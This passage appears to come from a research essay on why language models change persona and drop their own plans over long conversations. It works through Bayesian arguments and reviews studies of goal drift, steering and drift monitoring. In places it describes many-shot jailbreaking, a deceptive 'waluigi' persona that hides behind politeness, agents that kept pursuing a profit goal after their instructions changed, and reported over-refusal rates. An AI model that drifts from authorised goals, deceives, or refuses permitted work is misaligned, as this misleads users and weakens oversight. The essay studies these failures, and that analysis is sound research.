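Some of these changes would occur even in an ideal predictor. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the secret number being 60, 0.3 to 20 and 0.3 to 30. If the questioner asks for the number in a copy of the conversation, the most likely reply is 60. If the questioner then asks in the original conversation whether the number is above 50, "no" has a probability of 0.6. At temperature 0, which the researchers used wherever possible, the model gives the more likely answer, "no", which rules out 60. The most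 likely number conflicts with the most likely answer, so the reported choice changes without any forgetting or contradiction. This would not easily explain why Claude's choice changed after every answer in the number game.

When the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with a penalty for departing from its initial probabilities, the rate at which it changed its secret fell from 37% to 14%. But the model still contradicted itself in every conversation, so keeping the same secret and answering questions about it correctly seem to require different skills. Changing the secret also has no consequences for the model, whereas a user may lose their savings if an adviser changes a recommendation.

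### What these studies leave untested

Only the borrowed-record experiment by Menon and colleagues changes the evidence about an agent's character in an episode where the agent makes a series of trades, but it also changes several other things. Dragonevskiy varies the style of questions, but across separate prompts. The other two studies of isolated choices vary the wording, order or payoffs of the options. Arike and colleagues apply pressure during an episode, but their messages argue for a different goal and don't suggest a different speaker. Luo and colleagues add only questions and answers about the secret choice.

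None of these studies combines a controlled shift of persona with offers to swap an asset and swap it back for a fee. The trades at Apex Capital happen in sequence and affect later holdings, but no counterparty tries to profit from the agent's changes of mind. The researchers judge the agent against a goal from its instructions, not a plan it formed itself. These results therefore don't show whether a shift of persona exposes a current model to a money pump.

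Even a clear reversal could have several causes. Suppose a model says it will recommend the deposit account, and 20 turns later it recommends the shares. Repeating the final question from the same context would show whether the reversal was due to random sampling. Swapping the order of the options would show whether the model favours an option because of its position. If the model had lost track of its plan, it might be unable to state the plan when asked in a copy of the conversation, and a reminder should help. The reminder has to be neutral, because praising deposit accounts could also shift the model towards the persona of a cautious adviser.

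Legitimate learning is harder to rule out, because a new persona and a new reason can lead to the same recommendation. A plan can also include a switch, so the researcher needs to know what the original plan prescribed for that text.

### A branching test

The definitions of a plan and a persona posterior suggest an experiment that would separate these causes. It copies the conversation, as Luo and her colleagues did, but adds different text to each copy:

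1. Describe the user's savings and ask the model to plan its final recommendation. In separate copies, ask what it would do after reading each kind of passage used in step 3.
2. Copy the conversation from just after the plan, several hundred times.
3. Add one passage to each copy, keeping all the passages the same length. Some copies get a bold adviser talking about an unrelated subject, some a cautious adviser on the same subject, and some a neutral text. The rest get news that affects the payoffs, such as a notice that the deposit account will stop paying interest.
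4. Ask every copy for its final recommendation, listing the deposit account first in half of them and the shares first in the other half.
5. Compare each recommendation with what the original plan prescribed for that passage.

All the copies share the same history up to the added passage, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the passages. The passages need to be the same length because a long context can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains. The bold and cautious passages should give no information about the user or the investments, and every copy should include a note that the passage comes from an unrelated file. Researchers can check whether the passage shifted the persona by asking further copies unrelated questions that bold and cautious advisers would answer differently.

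| Cause of broken plans | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Chance | About the same rate after neutral, bold and cautious passages |
| Forgetting | A similar rise after every long passage, which shrinks with a neutral reminder |
| Option order | Recommendations that change when the order is reversed |
| Legitimate learning | Switches only where the original plan allowed for them |
| Persona shift | More switches to the shares after the bold passage than after the neutral one, and fewer after the cautious one |

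The persona account also predicts the size of the differences. In the earlier example, writing the plan raised the probability of the cautious adviser C from 0.80 to 0.92. If C always recommends the deposit account and B always recommends the shares, an ideal sampling system will recommend the deposit account in 92% of the neutral copies. The figure should drop to 43% after a bold passage that is 16 times as probable under B as under C, and rise above 99% after an equally strong cautious passage. Real characters overlap more in what they recommend, so the differences would probably be smaller.

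A few dozen copies in each group would be enough to detect a drop from 92% to 43%. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, would take nearly 700 copies per group. A test with ten runs per setting, like those of Menon and colleagues, could easily miss the smaller drop.

The copies with payoff news check for a different mistake, which is sticking with a recommendation when the plan was to change it. A model that planned to switch once the deposit account stopped paying interest should switch in those copies, and it breaks its plan if it recommends the account after every passage. Two of the models that kept maximising profit after their instructions changed show that this can happen.

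The researcher could then use the same copies to test for a money pump. The researcher would offer each copy a swap for a small fee, add a passage from the opposite persona, and offer to reverse the swap for another fee. In the control group, both passages would be neutral. A sampling system can pay for pointless swaps even when its posterior doesn't change, so only losses above the control group's could be attributed to the persona shift.

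## Does a long context restore coherence?

The branching test adds its passages soon after the plan, when the model has read little that would show which adviser is speaking. After a hundred turns, the adviser's identity may be much clearer. If the evidence keeps pointing to one persona, nearly all the posterior probability should end up on that persona, which is called posterior concentration. Once the probabilities have almost stopped changing, the model has little reason to drop its plans, so a long conversation might remove the incoherence that a short one allows.

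### The case for yes

Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. Text that is *e* (about 2.7) times as probable under C as under B adds one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, to the log odds of C. Suppose C is the true persona, meaning that the conversation is what C's presence would produce, and each turn adds 0.1 nats on average. This is weak evidence, because a turn worth 0.1 nats is only about 1.1 times as probable under C as under B. Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats, so a conversation that starts at even odds reaches 99 to 1 in about 46 turns.

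Some conversations take much longer because the evidence varies from turn to turn. If the log likelihood ratios are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1, Bayes' rule implies a variance of 0.2. The evidence would then still favour the wrong persona at turn 46 in about 6% of conversations, and it would take about 130 turns for 95% of conversations to reach odds of 99 to 1.

Concentration limits how far the averaging rule can depart from what the leading persona wants. Let that persona have probability 1 − ε, write *U* for its utilities, and write *V* for the posterior-weighted average of the other personas' utilities. Suppose the system picks option *a* although the leading persona would prefer *a*\*. Then *a* must have had at least as high an overall average:

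$$(1-\varepsilon)\,U(a) + \varepsilon V(a) \ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\,U(a^*) + \varepsilon V(a^*)$$

Collecting the *U* terms on one side gives the leading persona's loss:

$$U(a^*) - U(a) \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\big[V(a) - V(a^*)\big] \ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,R \ \le\ 2\varepsilon R$$

*R* is the range of utilities on the common scale, and the last step holds whenever ε is at most 1/2. In the savings example, utilities run from 0 to 10, so once C has probability 0.99, C can lose at most 0.2 from any choice. The tighter expression, before the last step, gives 0.101. A fund that C values at 9.9 and B at 10 comes close to the tighter limit. Its average is 9.901, against 9.9 for the deposit account, so the system recommends the fund and C loses 0.1.

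For the same reason, broken plans now lead to only small losses. If C still has probability 0.99 when the time comes to act, the system can drop its plan only for something almost as good by C's standards. Small losses could still add up over a hundred separate decisions. Under the sampling rule, the average loss is also at most 0.1 per decision, but it is less evenly spread. One time in a hundred the system acts as B, and C can then lose the full 10.

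Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved a version of the concentration argument for language models. They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In their setting, a hidden concept governs each training document, much as a persona might, and a prompt consists of *n* examples that share one concept, θ\*. Reading the prompt multiplies the weight of any rival concept θ, relative to θ\*, by

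$$\exp\big(n \cdot r_n(\theta)\big), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac1n \log \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If *r*ₙ settles at a negative number for every rival, the rivals fade and only θ\* remains. In the savings example, *r*ₙ settles at −0.1, and exp(−4.6) is about 0.01.

The proof assumes that θ\* is one of the concepts the model learned in training. It also assumes that the examples distinguish θ\* from every other concept clearly enough to outweigh the errors that arise because prompts, unlike ordinary documents, string together unrelated examples. A long conversation can violate either assumption.

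### Personas that the text cannot tell apart

C and B disagree about risk, but they would explain a tax form in the same words, so each turn about tax forms has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the log odds. After two hundred such turns, the probability of C is still 0.8, and the recommendation about the savings is as open as it was at the start. The same turns may well settle whether the adviser is chatty or formal, in which case the transcript would read like the work of one steady character even though that character's aims were still undecided.

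Xie and colleagues show that when concepts are too similar to distinguish, the model's expected error still falls as each example gets longer. This is reassuring if the next task resembles the examples, but much less so if the similar concepts lead to different answers on that task. A single question about risk could distinguish B from C better than hours of tax advice. An answer that is 16 times as probable under C as under B adds 2.8 nats of evidence for C, as much as 28 turns at the earlier rate.

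*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 forum essay, makes the bolder conjecture that a long enough conversation will end with the chatbot as a rebellious character. At first, the chatbot might be a well-behaved character (a "luigi") or a rebellious one pretending to be well behaved (a "waluigi"). A rude outburst rules out the luigi for good, but politeness never rules out the waluigi, because a pretender is polite too. The essay cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned rude in some conversations and, as far as the essay's author knew, was never seen to turn polite again. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, calls the essay's claim the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture to distinguish it from the effect itself, which is that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to elicit.

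The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't lower the luigi's probability on average if the model is calibrated. Suppose the luigi has probability 0.8 and the waluigi has an outburst on one turn in ten. The chance of an outburst on the next turn is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and an outburst would reduce the luigi's probability to zero. Otherwise, it rises slightly, to 0.8/0.98 = 0.816. The average over both outcomes is still 0.8, because the likely small rise offsets the unlikely fall to zero.

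A comment on the Waluigi effect mega post makes the same objection with two programs, one that outputs only zeros and one that outputs random bits. A perfect Bayesian starts with even odds on the two programs, generates bits by sampling from its own predictions, and updates after each bit. After ten zeros in a row, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of the zeros-only program. The Bayesian eventually produces a 1 in half of all runs, which matches the initial probability of the random program. In the other half, it becomes increasingly confident in the zeros-only program. Conversations with real models do not all go one way either. Lu and colleagues saw some writing conversations begin away from the Assistant and move back towards it.

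The part of the essay that holds up is its point that a patient pretender is hard to rule out. Each polite turn lowers the log-odds of a waluigi that slips on 1% of turns by only 0.01 nats, so it takes about 457 polite turns to move from even odds to 99 to 1 against it. Polite turns don't lower the odds of a waluigi that behaves perfectly until somebody asks about the savings. They don't raise its odds either, by the model's own probabilities, but a plan that depends on the savings advice is no safer after a thousand polite turns than after one.

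### When no persona fits

Suppose a user pastes in pages by a third adviser, who would tell her to pay off her mortgage, and asks the model to carry on in his place. The model knows only C and B. C opens 45% of paragraphs with a joke, B opens 95% with one, and the third adviser opens 60%. Each pasted paragraph adds, on average,

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.95} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.05} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

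to the log odds of C. Nine paragraphs take the model from even odds to 99 to 1, and it recommends the deposit account. It has become nearly certain of a persona that is not there.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that when none of the hypotheses is true, the posterior gathers near those with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true source. This divergence, which also appeared in the definition of incoherence, measures how closely the personas match in what they write. C can therefore be the nearest match because of its jokes, even if it is a poor match in what it wants for the user. The loss bound doesn't protect against this, because it counts losses by C's values rather than the user's.

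Two equally close hypotheses make a more awkward case. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior ends up confined to a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. If one of the hypotheses is true, the set contains only that one. Otherwise it may contain several, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior over them does not converge in any sense.

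Personas can behave this way too. Suppose the third adviser jokes in half of his paragraphs, while C jokes in a quarter and B in three quarters. Every joke then triples the odds of B, and every serious paragraph triples the odds of C. The log odds wander like the running score in a game of coin tosses, with no tendency to return. After 100 paragraphs there is a 62% chance that the odds are beyond 99 to 1 for one persona or the other, and if the text continues, the favoured persona will keep changing. The model is close to certain at most moments, so someone who checked it only once would probably conclude that it had settled. The upcrossing bound does not prevent these swings, because the text does not follow the model's predicted probabilities.

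The exact tie is contrived, and a large model has learned far more than two characters. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) also gives conditions under which the posterior settles on a single hypothesis even when none of the hypotheses is true. So the posterior usually concentrates on one persona eventually, but longer text doesn't make that persona more likely to be one that serves the user.

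### How long certainty lasts

Concentration slows a reversal but does not prevent it. Text worth 4.6 nats in favour of B brings odds of 99 to 1 against B back to even, whether it arrives over 46 turns or in one long pasted document. The bold passage from the savings example, which is 16 times as probable under B, lowers C from 0.99 to 0.86 and leaves the recommendation unchanged. A second independent passage of the same strength lowers C to 0.28 and reverses the recommendation, so after 46 turns of conversation, a reversal takes one more passage than it otherwise would.

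This slowness is a drawback if the right persona really has changed. A user may inherit money halfway through and want bolder advice. A model that assumes one fixed persona and has taken 46 turns to become sure of C will, at the same rate of evidence, need another 46 to get back to even odds. A model that allows for change will adapt faster, but it can never become as certain. Suppose the persona switches with probability *h* on each turn. If C has probability *p* after one turn, its probability going into the next is

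$$p(1-h) + (1-p)h \ \le\ 1-h$$

for any *h* below 1/2. With one switch expected every fifty turns, C can never enter a turn with a probability above 0.98, however long the conversation has been.

Software that shortens the context also limits the evidence available. If it keeps only the last 20 turns, and each provides 0.1 nats of evidence, the log odds stay around 2 on average and C around 0.88. The most C can lose from a choice rises from 0.1 to about 1.4. A summary might preserve more or less evidence than this. A single line mentioning that the adviser has been cautious throughout could carry most of the evidence, while a list of the user's accounts and tax band might carry none.

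Even if a model settles completely on one persona during a conversation, it may settle on a different one in the next. A model that treats its own words as evidence about its persona behaves as if it had drawn one persona at the start. If the probability of C is 0.8, about one conversation in five will therefore settle on B, provided nothing else favours either persona. Each conversation is then coherent by itself, but a user who asks about her savings on Monday and again on Tuesday will get different personas 32% of the time, and the second may confidently reverse the first one's plan.

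### Do real models accumulate evidence like this?

Xie and colleagues created a small artificial language in which every document had a hidden concept. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and they became more accurate with more or longer examples. The result shows that concentration can happen in a network, though the language was built to match the theory.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether the same curve describes commercial-scale models. For two personas their law gives the probability of the next example, after *n* examples of the same kind, as

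$$P(\text{next}) = \frac{\rho_C\,P_C^{\,Kn+1} + \rho_B\,P_B^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_C\,P_C^{\,Kn} + \rho_B\,P_B^{\,Kn}}$$

where ρ is each persona's starting probability, *P* is the probability it gives to such an example, and *K* adjusts how much each example counts. This is the posterior-weighted mixture again, written out for repeated evidence. As *n* grows, the persona with the larger *P* takes over.

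Arora and colleagues fitted the law to seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, filling the context with as many examples as it would hold. The law fitted about as well as three non-Bayesian curves, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. It extrapolated better on small networks trained on the artificial language. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 to 0.114 for the alternatives. The researchers conclude only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating. They also noticed that many models got worse near the end of their context windows, which a theory in which more text always brings more certainty would not predict. They left the last tenth of the context window out of the analysis.

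In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour and of three undesirable personality traits, but with enough examples in the prompt, their probability still rose close to its maximum. Each example provided as much evidence after tuning as before. If training makes an unwanted persona a hundred times less likely, the model needs 4.6 more nats of evidence to adopt it, or 46 more turns if each supplies 0.1 nats. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of bad behaviour, works this way, so a long context can also make a model settle on an unwanted persona.

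A good fit to averages doesn't show that the updating is Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the stricter test that Madden cites, which checks whether a model's own guesses shift its forecasts on average. They showed each model 50 outcomes of a coin with a fixed bias and let it generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian when they generated 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but departures were more frequent when they generated 100. Models also failed on other data, including made-up medical records in ordinary language.

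This fault is more likely to appear in a long conversation. Falck and colleagues note that if a model strays from Bayesian updating with probability *p* at each step, the probability that it strays at least once in *m* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. At 1% per step, that is 63% after 100 steps. They also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty shrank with more observations. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than Bayes' rule requires, while Mistral 7B and the largest version of GPT-3 came closer to the required rate. All of these models are now several generations old, and predicting coin flips, as they did here, doesn't involve inferring a character.

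The newer work by Bigelow and colleagues used persona questions, and their fitted curve changes the figure of 46 turns considerably. In their formula, the log odds grow with *N* to the power 1 − α, so later examples count for less. If the first turn adds 0.1 nats, going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 46 turns with α at 0, about 120 with α at 0.2, and about 2,100 with α at 0.5. These values of α are only illustrations, but they show that a modest discount on repeated evidence pushes near-certainty beyond the length of most conversations.

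All the examples in that experiment pointed to the same persona, so the formula does not cover a change of persona. If the discount applies to any text that arrives late, contrary text will also have little effect, and the posterior will become harder to shift as the context grows. If the discount applies only to repetition, text from a new character could get full weight, while the long, repetitive history before it got little. A new persona could then easily displace one established over a long context. Switching personas after 20, 50 and 100 examples could show which of these is right.

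### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead of growing with the conversation. At each turn, they measured drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation. In one task, three small or mid-sized models had to write formal text in exactly three bullet points while the user pressed them for eight turns to be more conversational and personal. In the other, the models played customers pursuing a goal with a shop or an airline.

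The divergence stayed within a band and sometimes fell. To estimate where it was heading, the researchers fitted a line to its changes:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}$$

If *b* is negative, high values tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at a level of −*a*/*b*. Reminding the model of its goal lowered this level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The study's results on reminders are more convincing than the rest. A negative slope is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. Pure noise around a constant level would produce one too, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a lower one. Eight turns is also a short time for finding a long-run level. Much of the divergence was probably never drift, since different models disagree about the next token from the first turn. A steady gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 may mostly reflect the difference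 between the models.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports contrary findings from two other studies. Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of model follow instructions less faithfully as a conversation grows, and Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models gradually forget a user's constraints and return to their default behaviour. Both sets of findings can be right. If an instruction's contribution to the log odds fades while the starting probabilities stay fixed, the posterior moves back towards those probabilities and then stays there. Drift would then level off at the default persona, and the model would lose the assigned persona and its plans.

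Very long sessions show no sign of steady concentration. The drift that Ding and colleagues found in long coding sessions did not build up gradually. In the tests by Menon and colleagues, the newer models that held to their investment goal had it in their instructions from the beginning, so they did not need to accumulate evidence for it.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* shows most clearly how conversations settle down. The researchers had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies began in a region shared by all the models and moved to a region characteristic of that model. The replies reached similar regions when the researchers repeated selected debates with new random seeds, and when they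 replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. The conversations would agree less than this if each drew its persona from a broad mixture.

A model's final position also depended on its partner. In debates between different models, each moved towards the other's usual region, but unequally. Claude Haiku moved little but shifted its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. A model's steadiness as an adviser might therefore depend partly on who is talking to it. The positions describe how the replies read, though, and two models can come to sound alike without their goals becoming more alike.

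The same paper recounts that in 2025 Anthropic observed two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking freely. More than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols, an ending Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Evidence arriving during the conversation cannot explain an ending this predictable, since a calibrated model would have given it a probability of about 0.9 at the start. Perhaps a single persona was present throughout and behaves this way after enough turns with a copy of itself, in which case its plans could have allowed for the ending. Another possibility, which has been proposed as an explanation, is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tone until nothing else was left. In that case, both copies moved away from where they started as the conversation settled, and a plan made in the first few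 turns would have had little chance of surviving to the end.

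## Should a model be held to its earlier plan, and how?

A model's failure to keep its plan matters only if the plan was worth keeping. In the savings example, the adviser at the start of the conversation plans to recommend the deposit account, but the adviser at the end would recommend the shares. Anyone who wants the model to keep its plan first needs a reason to prefer the earlier adviser's recommendation.

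### Whose judgement counts?

The earlier adviser took both personas into account, giving C's aims a weight of 0.8 and B's a weight of 0.2. By the end, B may have most of the weight, perhaps because of a pasted paragraph that had nothing to do with the user. That shift alone doesn't justify dropping the earlier plan, just as a treasurer gains no new right to spend a committee's agreed budget as she likes when the other members go home.

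This reasoning fails when something happens that nobody thought of. The proof that Bayesian updating preserves plans assumed a complete list of the texts that might arrive, and no real planner has one. Suppose the plan is to use an account that allows no withdrawals for a year, and at turn 30 the user mentions that she will need the money for an operation in March. The plan has no branch for this, and the earlier adviser would have chosen differently if it had known, so simply following the plan serves neither the user nor the earlier adviser's aims.

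The later adviser has read everything the earlier one had, plus the conversation since. If evidence caused every change in its weights, deferring to it is the better policy, which is why switching after a real signal was worth 9.2 on average, compared with 8 for never switching. But the later adviser can have more information and still have worse judgment. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* retells Peter Hammond's example of a potential addict. He would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. His second choice is never to start, and his last is to become addicted. Once he has started, he prefers to go on. He knows more about the drug by then, but that isn't why he wants to continue. Similarly, forty turns of joking with a user about getting rich may change an adviser's weights without giving it any evidence for the change.

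On a third view, neither adviser has authority. The money is the user's, and C and B are characters in a text, so what should happen depends on the instructions of the user or the developer. This view explains why it was a failure when some of the models that Menon and colleagues tested kept maximising profit after their instructions had changed, since neither the user nor the developer still authorised that aim.

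Instructions can also be ambiguous or conflict. C would take "look after my savings" to mean the deposit account, and B might take it to mean the shares. Or the user may write in her first message, "If I get excited and ask for shares, talk me out of it," and then order shares twenty turns later. The conflict is then between the user's own earlier and later instructions rather than between two advisers. A model that obeys her latest message fails her as Ulysses's crew would have failed him by untying the ropes.

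The third view still has an advantage over the others when a model's personas share no aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets aside people so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns, since inconsistency may be inevitable for them. Such a model could be in the same position, and the user's interests would then supply the lasting concern. A workable compromise is to take the aims from the user's considered instructions, fill any gaps with the earlier weights, and take the facts from the later standpoint. A change is then acceptable if the earlier adviser would have approved it after learning only the new fact. By this test, the operation in March justifies a change but forty turns of jokes do not.

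### Does the past still matter?

Decision theorists have long argued about a related question under the name of separability. An agent's choices are separable if, at every point, it chooses as it would if the remaining options were a brand-new problem. Lotito explains the dispute with a gamble that the philosopher Edward McClennen adapted from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The agent first picks one of two options:

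- **Option 1** pays $2,401 with probability 34%, and $1 otherwise.
- **Option 2** pays nothing with probability 66%. Otherwise the agent chooses between $2,400 for certain and a further gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34.

Suppose the agent would take the certain $2,400 if offered only the last choice. But when it looks ahead from the start, it prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, and even to option 1. No expected-utility maximiser has this combination of preferences.

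| Chooser | What it does | What it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks option 2 to gamble, then takes the $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Foresees this and picks option 1 | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Picks option 2 and gambles as planned | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive chooser's prospects are one dollar worse than option 1's. The resolute chooser gets the prospect it liked best at the start, but only by giving up separability, since it would have taken the $2,400 if it had faced the same choice as a new problem. Hammond holds that only the consequences still open to an agent should count, which rules out preferences like these. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that a risk the agent has already run is "consumed" but still relevant,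 just as a large lunch affects what someone wants for dinner.

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, extend the debate to preferences for fairness, where separability, the view that only the remaining options count, looks less plausible. Suppose two sisters share savings that they cannot split, and one wants the deposit account while the other wants the shares. A fair adviser might toss a coin. If the coin favours the deposit account and only the remaining options count, the adviser faces the same choice as before and should toss again, and so on forever. The adviser can stop after one toss only if it matters that the other sister had her chance.

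*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) challenges the argument that agents without separable preferences end up badly off by their own standards. If an agent cares about risk for its own sake, its choices may serve what it cares about even when they leave it with less money.

These arguments make it reasonable to let the past affect a present choice, but they give less support to a plan when the persona that made it is gone. The resolute gambler still ranks the original prospects the same way and can appeal to that ranking when it is time to act. After a shift from C to B, the old ranking may remain only as a sentence in the context. Machina's defence also doesn't help an averaging system, because with fixed weights the system maximises expected utility, so its choices are already separable.

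The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a different reason to keep plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks rationality favours sticking to a plan that has no problem, and asks planners to consider how they will see things at the end. This helps someone tempted to skip a pension payment, who can expect to regret it. It doesn't help decide between C and B, because an adviser that ends as C will regret the shares and one that ends as B will regret the deposit account. It is more useful to ask what the user will regret.

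Researchers can test separability by giving the model the remaining options and all the relevant facts in a fresh context. If its recommendation differs from the one in the long conversation, something in the history other than those facts is affecting the model. That influence could be a commitment that deserves weight or only a mood.

### The price of firmness

Most ways of holding a model to its plan also make it slower to respond to real news. In the savings example, suppose the bold text has just arrived, and let *q* be the probability that it reflects what the user wants. If it does, the shares are worth 8 and the deposit account 2. If it doesn't, the values are the other way round. Then

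$$\text{keep the plan: } 2q + 8(1-q) = 8 - 6q, \qquad \text{switch: } 8q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 6q$$

Keeping the plan is better only if *q* is below one half, so a developer who makes the model ignore all such texts is assuming that most of them are noise. A remedy that distinguished the two kinds would be worth 8 in both cases.

### Writing the plan down

The easiest remedy is to keep the plan in the context and repeat it. This mainly addresses forgetting, but it may also slow a persona shift, since a restated plan is further evidence of the persona that made it. In the study by Dongre and colleagues, reminders given only at the fourth and seventh turns reduced drift, though the study did not measure whether the models kept to a plan.

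*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may not carry out its plan. Drift can build up from actions that each look plausible, and a check at the end may find the problem only after most of the work is done. The paper proposes training a second agent to notice and correct drift during the work. A supervisor given only the goal and the latest action would have less text that could make it drift too, but it could also miss the remark about the operation.

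A reminder should use the original plan's wording. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) reports a portfolio experiment in which each model was asked to state its goal at the end. Models that had drifted further were more likely to state the wrong goal. Asking a model to restate its plan from memory could therefore replace the plan with the new persona's version.

The same experiment shows that steady behaviour can be a poor sign of commitment. Models under pressure could keep to their goal by repeating the pattern of their first responses. They drifted mainly when the task required them to change what they were doing, and more through inaction than through wrong actions. For example, an adviser that keeps repeating "deposit account" will seem committed to its plan until the plan requires it to switch.

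Restating a plan can also outweigh real evidence. Suppose the model repeats its plan three times and counts each repetition as independent evidence, three times as likely from C as from B. The odds of C rise from 4 to 108. If the user then asks for a bolder adviser, in words 16 times as likely under B, the model gives C a probability of 0.87 when it should give 0.2. Writing down the condition as well as the recommendation helps. "Recommend the deposit account unless the user says she can afford to lose the money" preserves the plan worth 9.2, while the recommendation alone is worth 8.

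### Prompting or training a steadier character

Developers can also describe the adviser in the system prompt, the instructions at the start of the context. This makes the model more likely to start with the persona they want, though the prompt's influence may fade as the conversation gets longer. *R2A* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt for an "accountable professional" who holds a position under pressure but changes it for better evidence. The prompt improved Qwen3 8B's results in six of twelve settings and worsened them in the other six.

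They then trained the same model to behave this way without the prompt. In the first stage, it learned from descriptions of the character, explanations of when each principle applies, and worked examples. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the right kind of response, such as keeping its position under unsupported pressure or changing it when given stronger evidence. The table gives percentages except in the first row.

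| Measure | Original model | Fixed prompt | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turn at which it gave up its position in a debate | 2.79 | 2.52 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Accuracy on a test with counterfactual passages | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Answered when it had enough information | 73.0 | 54.5 | 99.9 | 77.3 |
| Asked when information was missing | 71.0 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 85.1 |
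| Rejected requests on a test of excessive refusal | 21.5 | 69.5 | 56.9 | 43.7 |

When the prompt told the model not to cave in, it caved in slightly sooner. Full training delayed caving in by about one turn and improved accuracy on the counterfactual passages, so a model can become both firmer and more responsive. Without the first stage of training, the model stopped asking for missing information altogether. The fully trained model outperformed the original in ten of the twelve settings but still refused too often.

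Zhang and colleagues also compared 165 versions of the prompt. Those that made the model intervene more often when it should, for example by challenging a false premise, generally also made it intervene more often when it shouldn't. None did as well as the trained model on both measures. This is good evidence that training can avoid a trade-off that prompting cannot, at least for one character. The main results come from a single small model, and a 14-billion-parameter version gained less, beating its original in eight settings. None of the tests asked a model to make a plan and keep to it.

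Training addresses the persona shift itself by making rival personas less likely from the start. This delays a shift more than it prevents one, because enough contrary text can still bring an unlikely persona back. What the developer rewards also matters. According to Marks and colleagues' account of post-training, rewarding a model for keeping its plan after the user mentions her operation would favour a character who doesn't care about her.

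A steadier character is also more dangerous if its aims are bad. Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risks from deception and manipulation. Agents that resist drift might also be harder to correct.

### Steering the network

Steering changes the network's activations directly, so it can counter a persona shift whether or not evidence caused the shift, but it cannot restore a forgotten plan. Anthropic reports that steering against an unwanted trait after training reversed the personality change but made the models less capable. Steering towards the trait during training worked better. Because the steering already supplied the trait, the models learned less of it from the data, and they lost little or none of their general ability. Both results concern changes that training produced in two small models, not shifts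 within a conversation.

Activation capping acts during a conversation, but it would probably not keep the model to the deposit account, because C and B are both professional advisers and may both sit near the Assistant's end of the axis. A developer would instead need a direction for caution about money. A constant push of 1.4 nats along it would bring the odds after the bold text back from 1:4 to even, but it would also weaken the effect of a sincere request for bolder advice by the same amount.

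Using the direction as an alarm would leave the model more responsive. When the model moves towards B, the software could show it the original plan and prompt it to name the new fact that justifies a change. Anthropic proposes monitoring so that people can step in when a model drifts, but its tests did not involve plans.

### If something other than a persona is in charge

All these remedies assume that the model's aims belong to its personas. Marks and colleagues leave open whether some of the model's agency lies outside them. For example, post-training might create a "router", a simple mechanism that selects personas. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change persona whenever a user seemed bored, even if no persona had engagement as a goal.

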